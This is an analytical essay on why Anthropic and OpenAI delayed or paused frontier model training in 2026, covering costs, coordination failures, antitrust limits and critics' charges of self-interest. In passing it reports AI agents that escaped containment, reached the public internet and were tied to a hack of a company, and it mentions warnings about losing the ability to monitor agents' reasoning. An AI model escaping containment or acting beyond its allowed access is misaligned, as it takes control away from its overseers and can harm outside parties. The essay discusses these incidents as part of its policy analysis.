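Anthropic denies that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred, prompted its training delay. That may well be true in a narrow sense, but Amodei wrote in September that the growing use of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had hardened his view, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

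He also admitted to similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, which he blamed partly on poor filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic is now strengthening its training environments as part of its safety work, so the incidents seem to have influenced its plans even if none triggered the delay.

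### How far a company will go alone

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then negotiate worldwide. Infobae noted that Amodei shared the diagnosis of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned in alarm, but that admitting evaluators was the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone.

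thezvi reads the October prospectus as taking the same position, that Anthropic would admit evaluators but the rest of the programme had to apply across the industry. Yet according to Tech Trenches, the prospectus also disclosed, among its risk factors, that Anthropic had recently chosen to delay training a new model "for more than a month". The November announcement was mostly a fuller account of that decision, which investors could already have read about.

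These two positions are compatible. Anthropic was willing to accept one delay that it thought it could absorb, but not to go slower indefinitely while others went ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI consiglia di rallentare lo sviluppo dei modelli AI*, he wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally stop scaling up if necessary, but he thought broader action was needed. Chen said that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier.

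Delaying a new model can be expensive. In a recent quarter, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Thezvi puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If a delay set growth at that rate back by six weeks, revenue in each later quarter would be about 16% lower, or $2.6 billion on a quarter of that size. The real cost is probably lower, because Anthropic may make up some of the lost time and new models do not account for all its growth.

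Sales figures cannot yet show what the later training date cost Anthropic. A model that starts training in January instead of November would not have been on sale in either month, so its absence does not explain why any customers moved to Google in the autumn. Anthropic may lose business sooner from its separate decision to pause the general release of some new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the pause and quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly".

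The waiting period shows most clearly how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same. On its own, Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of research on stronger models for 14 days. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

If a company trained a better model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of such research for 12% of its time as the best model, and a 90-day wait would do so for 75%. But the longer wait would give evaluators far more time. CBS News reports that Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

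Amodei may be asking Congress for more than he expects to get, and he says Anthropic could lengthen its own wait. Still, wanting several times as much of a defence once everyone has to provide it is what the free-riding view predicts. This evidence also has an advantage over comparisons between companies, because both waiting periods come from the same person in the same essay, with the same information about the danger.

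### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Suppose a company would lose $3 billion by delaying a model alone. It would lose $2.5 billion because customers would switch to rivals, and $0.5 billion because it would sell the better model later. If the delay would save the company $1 billion in accident costs, it will not delay alone. If its rivals delayed too, customers would have no newer model to switch to, so the company would lose only $0.5 billion and would gain $0.5 billion overall. The companies would fail to coordinate even though each would prefer that they all delay.

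Amodei also argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company's failure could endanger the public even if most others followed safety standards. In that respect, AI safety resembles a weakest-link defence.

Competition law is an obstacle to the obvious remedy, an agreement between AI companies, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. This rule is sensible, since a safety pact could affect customers much as a cartel would. They would have to wait longer for better models, and companies that had stopped racing might also stop cutting prices. Companies are less likely to run into legal trouble if they publish test methods or jointly pay for research, because each remains free to release what it likes.

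Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Infobae, he wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors can discuss limits. An exemption looks unlikely for now. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to preserve American dominance. Several companies, including Anthropic, signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models, but Amodei has since asked for stronger rules.

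Companies can also copy one another without an agreement. After Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Such a promise is easier to match than a delay, since admitting evaluators does not drive customers to a rival. On 30 November OpenAI asked every frontier company to commit to never building superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. But OpenAI set no threshold, date or means of enforcement, so a rival could accept without slowing down.

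A joint slowdown would last only if each company knew that the others were keeping to it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run. Embedded evaluators could check such dates, but thezvi says that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the redacted information may deserve protection, but a rival that receives a redacted report has less reason to hold back its own model.

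Leads in AI are also short. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. A six-week delay would use up about a third of that four-month lead. The leading companies could therefore agree among themselves to slow down briefly, but a longer slowdown would have to include the companies behind them.

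### Lasting change, reaction or self-interest

OpenAI said its August measures had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" so that it could meet higher standards for developing and testing models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It paused work in September after agents escaped again and reached the public internet, even though the company had introduced preventive measures. The new incident seems to have renewed OpenAI's attention to the problem. But reaching the internet is less serious than hacking a company, so OpenAI was also stopping work over a smaller failure than the one in July.

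OpenAI's incentives had changed less than its procedures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company described how AI was speeding up its research on the same September weekend that Pachocki called for a slowdown. *Pacing our model development*, an OpenAI newsletter, describes a flywheel in which better models bring users and revenue, which pay for the computing power to build the next models. A company funded this way can slow down for a while, but every month of delay threatens the funding for its other plans, including safety.

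In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company gave his communication with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. OpenAI cites a "significant breach of trust" and denies that raising safety concerns played any part, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If the researchers are right, OpenAI gave safety more computers while making its staff more afraid to act on their findings. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the two accounts, so the firings are weak evidence either way about whether OpenAI reordered its priorities.

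The evidence for a lasting change is somewhat stronger at Anthropic. Its delay came months after the July disclosures, when a short-lived reaction should have been fading, and the company moved experienced people off the teams that build its products. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and updated two other leading models on 9 November. Its safety measures have delayed future models more than they have limited the supply of current ones.

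Critics see self-interest in the timing. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event, and that the November essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The author concedes that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

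The coincidence is less striking than it looks because Anthropic had many such events. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fell within eleven days of one of these dates, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had an 86% chance of looking well timed.

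The charge that regulation would shield Anthropic from competition is stronger. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has raised $81 billion can easily bear the costs of government testing, embedded evaluators and a long wait, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money. The arithmetic supports this for fixed costs. If compliance cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10% for a company with $1 billion in revenue.

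The proposed waiting period could help challengers. It covers new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mainly slow the leading companies. A challenger whose model was not significantly more capable than existing ones might not have to wait. Amodei also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits in return for complying with the law, a protection that would be valuable to incumbents.

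A draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress, reported by Politico on 16 October, is better evidence for the critics. It would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured.

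Two days after the full text surfaced, or perhaps after Politico's first report (Tech Trenches is unclear on this), an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state law. Amodei's November essay then argued that federal law should be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. The company may have changed its mind, or it may ask for less in private than in public. The essay names no bill or sponsor for the 60-to-90-day wait, so Anthropic has not yet had to support a text that would bind it.
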